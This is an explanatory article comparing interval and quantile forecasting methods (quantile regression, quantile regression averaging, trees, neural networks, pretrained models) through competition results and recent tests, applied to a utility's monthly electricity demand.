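Neural networks pass the regressors through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Some of these functions continue in a straight line outside the data and others level off, so the choice of function partly determines how the network extends a trend. A network can have a separate output for each horizon and quantile level, so the interval can widen with the horizon by an amount learned from past data. It can also train on thousands of series at once and learn the seasonal patterns they share. A single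 series of 72 months gives it little to learn from.

### Large pretrained models

Developers train these networks on huge collections of series from many fields. The user supplies the past values of a new series and gets a forecast without fitting anything. Many models use the pinball loss and output nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%. The lowest and highest of these form an 80% interval, but for a 90% interval the utility would need a model that also outputs the 5% and 95% quantiles.

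A pretrained model forecasts a new series from how similar patterns continued in other series, without an equation for the new series' trend or season. To put series of different sizes on a common scale, the software subtracts an average of the past values and divides by their standard deviation, then reverses both steps after forecasting. The 72 months of demand have an average of about 537 GWh and a standard deviation of about 37 GWh. On the common scale, the centre rises from 1.7 in the latest January to 2.0 in the next. A network trained on many growing series can forecast that rise, whereas a tree could not.

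The best choice of average can depend on how much history is available. Vilhes, Gasso and Alaya (2026), in *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?*, trained the same 300-million-parameter network with six ways of rescaling the data. They tested it on about 115,000 series at horizons of 32 to 512 steps. With 256 or 512 past values, the best method updated the average as the series went on and also compressed extreme values. With 128 past values, which is closer to the utility's 72, an average from the beginning of the series worked best.

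Several of the most accurate pretrained models of late 2026 still rely on separate processing steps to handle trends. Before forecasting, their software replaces a strongly trending series with its period-to-period changes, and afterwards it adds up the forecast changes. One procedure combines the uncertainties of these changes by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. When the changes are independent and equally uncertain, this is the $\sqrt{h}$ rule. The developers then use held-out data to adjust how fast the intervals widen. The software also sorts crossed quantiles.

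### Quantile regression averaging

Jakub Nowotarski and Rafał Weron proposed using quantile regression at a later stage, after other models have made their point forecasts. If a utility has two such forecasts for each month, $\hat y_{1,t}$ and $\hat y_{2,t}$, the limit at level τ is

$$Q_\tau(y_t) = \beta_0(\tau) + \beta_1(\tau)\,\hat y_{1,t} + \beta_2(\tau)\,\hat y_{2,t}.$$

The forecaster fits the coefficients by minimising the pinball loss over past forecasts and outcomes. The regression does not include the date, so trend and season enter only through the two forecasts. The method therefore works with any models that produce those forecasts, including trees and ARIMA.

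The past forecasts have to have been made before the outcomes were known. Fitted values from the same data would have errors that are too small, which would make the intervals too narrow. At a horizon of 24 months, the utility would have only 13 forecasts made in advance. None of the 13 outcomes could lie below a fitted 5% limit, so quantile regression averaging is practical only for the utility's shortest horizons, if at all.

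The interval's width also depends only on the forecasts. In the demand series, the regression would give wider intervals to months with high forecasts, because winter demand is both high and erratic. But the trend raises the forecasts too, so the intervals would widen from year to year even though the noise stays the same. Adding a winter dummy would reduce this problem. Good forecasts of the same series also tend to be similar, which makes their separate coefficients unstable, so one variant first condenses a large set of forecasts into a few common factors.

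### Energy and retail competitions

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 was an early large test of quantile forecasts. Its organisers, Hong, Pinson and colleagues, report in *Probabilistic energy forecasting* (2016) that it drew 581 participants from 61 countries to four tracks on electricity load, prices, wind and solar power.

The load track is the most relevant to the utility, because a linear quantile regression with only time features took part. Every team had to forecast 99 quantiles for each hour of the following month, in 12 scored rounds, for one load series. The final score was the average percentage by which a team's pinball loss improved on a benchmark, with later rounds counting more. Haben and Giasemidis calculated what their time-only regression would have scored over all the rounds:

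| Forecast | Improvement on the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Competition's winning team | 50.8% |
| Time-only quantile regression | 48.7% |
| Best method based on past loads at similar times | 48.7% |
| Weighted mix of several methods | 51.4% |

Haben and Giasemidis fitted the regression to only 500 days of data, with a separate equation for each hour of the day and no weekday terms. A trend is hard to separate from the yearly seasonal pattern in such a short record, but they had to extend the trend by only a month. They were surprised by how well the regression did and suggested it as a benchmark for more complicated methods.

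The result makes the regression look somewhat better than it was. Haben and Giasemidis introduced it in the ninth of 15 rounds, three of which were practice, so its score for the earlier rounds is retrospective. The official benchmark was also weak, since it used last year's load as the forecast for all 99 quantiles. In four rounds, the regression did worse than the methods based on past loads at similar times. Still, without using weather data, it came within about two percentage points of the winner.

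Models that use past values and temperature can outperform simpler regressions even a month ahead. In *Lasso Estimation for GEFCom2014 Probabilistic Electric Load Forecasting*, Ziel and Liu (2016) modelled load and temperature together on the same data, using up to 1,200 hours of past load and a penalty that removes unhelpful regressors. Their average pinball loss over 12 months was 6.4% and 7.6% lower than those of two benchmarks based on ordinary multiple regression. Their intervals widen with the horizon, and their trend terms level off instead of extending past growth. Ziel later used the same approach in a competition with year-ahead forecasts and finished in the top two of 16 teams. Neither benchmark was a quantile regression on time features, so the gain over that model is unknown.

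In the price track, teams repeatedly forecast electricity prices for the next 24 hours as new data arrived. They had two and a half years of hourly prices as well as load forecasts, according to *Probabilistic energy forecasting through quantile regression in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2024). The top two teams used variants of quantile regression averaging. Their result is strong evidence for the method at short horizons with plentiful data, which is the opposite of the utility's situation.

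The M5 competition moved the field towards tree-based models. *The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) describes the part on uncertainty, in which teams forecast nine quantiles for each of the next 28 days across 42,840 series of unit sales at Walmart. The organisers scored the forecasts by a scaled pinball loss. *Forecasting with trees* (2021) reports that tree-based entries, mainly boosted trees, dominated the top ranks for both point forecasts and uncertainty. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023), an account by one entrant, notes that earlier M competitions had favoured statistical methods such as exponential smoothing and ARIMA.

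The organisers' benchmarks included those two methods but not linear quantile regression. The competition also suited tree models, because they could learn from thousands of related products and their inability to continue a trend matters little over 28 days.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Statnett's test, published in 2026, included linear quantile regression and quantile regression averaging, though only briefly. Its 80% intervals were for flows a short time ahead.

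| Method | Interval score |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees with the pinball loss | 218 |
| Quantile regression averaging, two models | 242 |
| Conformal intervals scaled by predicted error | 269 |
| Linear quantile regression | 269 |
| Resampled errors from new data | 301 |
| Neural networks with random weights | 308–318 |
| Resampled errors from the latest 20 periods | 413 |

The result for linear quantile regression comes from an early experiment with fewer regressors and a slightly different test set, so Statnett warns against comparing it directly with the others. Its regressors described the power market and the cables, not trend or season, and their relation to the flow is far from linear, which favours trees. When Statnett cut off the tree intervals at the physical limits of the cables, the score improved from 218 to 214.

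Older methods do much better on ordinary business and economic series. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Convolutionally Low-Rank Models with Modified Quantile Regression for Interval Time Series Forecasting*, compared 95% intervals on the 100,000 series of the M4 competition, including 48,000 monthly series forecast up to 18 months ahead. They also used hourly data on electricity use (321 series) and road traffic (862 series), with forecasts up to 96 hours ahead. The table gives interval scores divided by the typical seasonal change in each series.

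| Method | Monthly series | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 9.4 | 9.1 | 27.2 |
| ARIMA | 9.9 | 12.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepTCN, a neural network with the pinball loss | 23.0 | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| DeepAR, a neural network with a fixed distribution type | 19.9 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 9.4 | 8.1 | 12.2 |

On monthly data, exponential smoothing's score was less than half that of either neural network, DeepTCN or DeepAR (lower is better). DeepTCN's coverage was within two percentage points of the target, so its poor score must come from intervals that were too wide or badly placed. DeepAR's intervals covered only about 70% of outcomes. The networks did far better on traffic data, which are richer and have a strong daily pattern.

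Zhu and colleagues' own method treats the future as a missing part of the series and fills it in using patterns from the past. Despite its name, it is weak evidence for the pinball loss, because they replaced a step that follows from the loss with a simple average to make the calculation more stable, and they made the lower limit a mirror image of the upper one. The version with the original step scored 10.1 on monthly series, slightly worse than ARIMA. The comparison did not include linear quantile regression with time features.

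A test by Besher and colleagues shows how much the amount of data matters. They trained a neural network with the pinball loss on 132 months of the airline passenger series, then forecast the last 12 months. Its CRPS was 56.5 thousand passengers, the worst of 13 models. On hourly traffic from 963 sensors, forecast 24 hours ahead, a network of the same type had the best CRPS and interval score of 13 models.

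For the airline series, the pretrained model TimesFM-2.5 did best of the 13 models, with a CRPS of 15.5 thousand and 11 of the 12 outcomes inside its intervals. But the comparison had no simple benchmark. One such benchmark raises each month's 1959 figure by 12.4%, the growth in the yearly total from 1958 to 1959. It gives no interval, so its CRPS is just its average error, which is 13.4 thousand for 1960. That would have beaten all 13 models, though with only one test year this could be luck. The pretrained models may also have been trained on the 1960 figures, because the series is so common in textbooks and software.

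Larger benchmarks guard against both problems. fev-bench, which many developers of pretrained models use, has 100 forecasting tasks from different fields, and developers try to remove its series from their training data. It scores quantile forecasts by the pinball loss, scaled so that series of different sizes count equally, and compares them with a forecast that repeats the last season. Pretrained models rank highest. However, the standard quantile levels run from 10% to 90%, so a good score is weak evidence of accuracy at the 5% and 95% limits, and an average over 100 tasks may not apply to one monthly series forecast two years ahead. Developers don't usually include linear quantile regression with time features in the comparison.

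### When the simple model is worth using

The 2014 competition is therefore the best direct evidence for the time-only model, but it covers forecasts only one month ahead. The table gives some idea of what to expect with the utility's longer horizons and short record. It shows approximate interval scores calculated for the demand series over the next 24 months, with each method fitted to only the 72 observations. All the models have the correct trend and seasonal terms. The scores rely on large-sample formulas, so those for quantile regression are the least certain.

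| Method | Expected interval score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, one standard deviation for the year | 64 |
| Quantile regression with a winter dummy | 54 |
| Ordinary regression, separate standard deviations for winter and the rest of the year | 49 |
| True quantiles | 44 |

Quantile regression clearly does better than the usual interval because it allows for the erratic winters. But a forecaster who already knows that winters are erratic can do better still with ordinary regression and two standard deviations, because that method estimates the spread from every observation instead of a few extreme ones. This advantage depends on the noise being close to normally distributed, which it would not be if cold spells occasionally produced very high demand.

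Speed is not a strong reason to choose quantile regression over exponential smoothing, because the utility's model and exponential smoothing both take a fraction of a second to fit on any computer. Zhu and colleagues measured average computing times per monthly series of 0.03 seconds for exponential smoothing, 0.7 for ARIMA and about 3 for the neural networks, which also needed a graphics processor. These differences are unimportant for a single series but matter to a retailer with a million products.

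A better reason to use these models is that their coefficients are easy to interpret. The utility can see from the winter dummy that its upper limit is 23 GWh higher from November to February, and can check whether that is plausible. It can also see how the limits will continue after month 72. Trees, neural networks and pretrained models give no such summary, so a forecaster has to find their mistakes by testing them.

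More flexible models are harder to interpret and don't always forecast much better. Chi and colleagues used neural networks and a large set of economic indicators to forecast quantiles of US unemployment one month ahead. Nonlinear terms improved accuracy only slightly, whereas shrinking the coefficients was essential. Their linear models used far more information than the date, so this result supports linear quantile regression in general more than the time-only version.

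The main objection to the time-only version is that it ignores the latest observations. When demand has stayed above the line for several months, exponential smoothing and ARIMA raise the next forecast, and a pretrained model probably does too. In the Rhode Island study, adding past values to the time features halved the CRPS one day ahead. The benefit is smaller at long horizons if departures from the trend fade.
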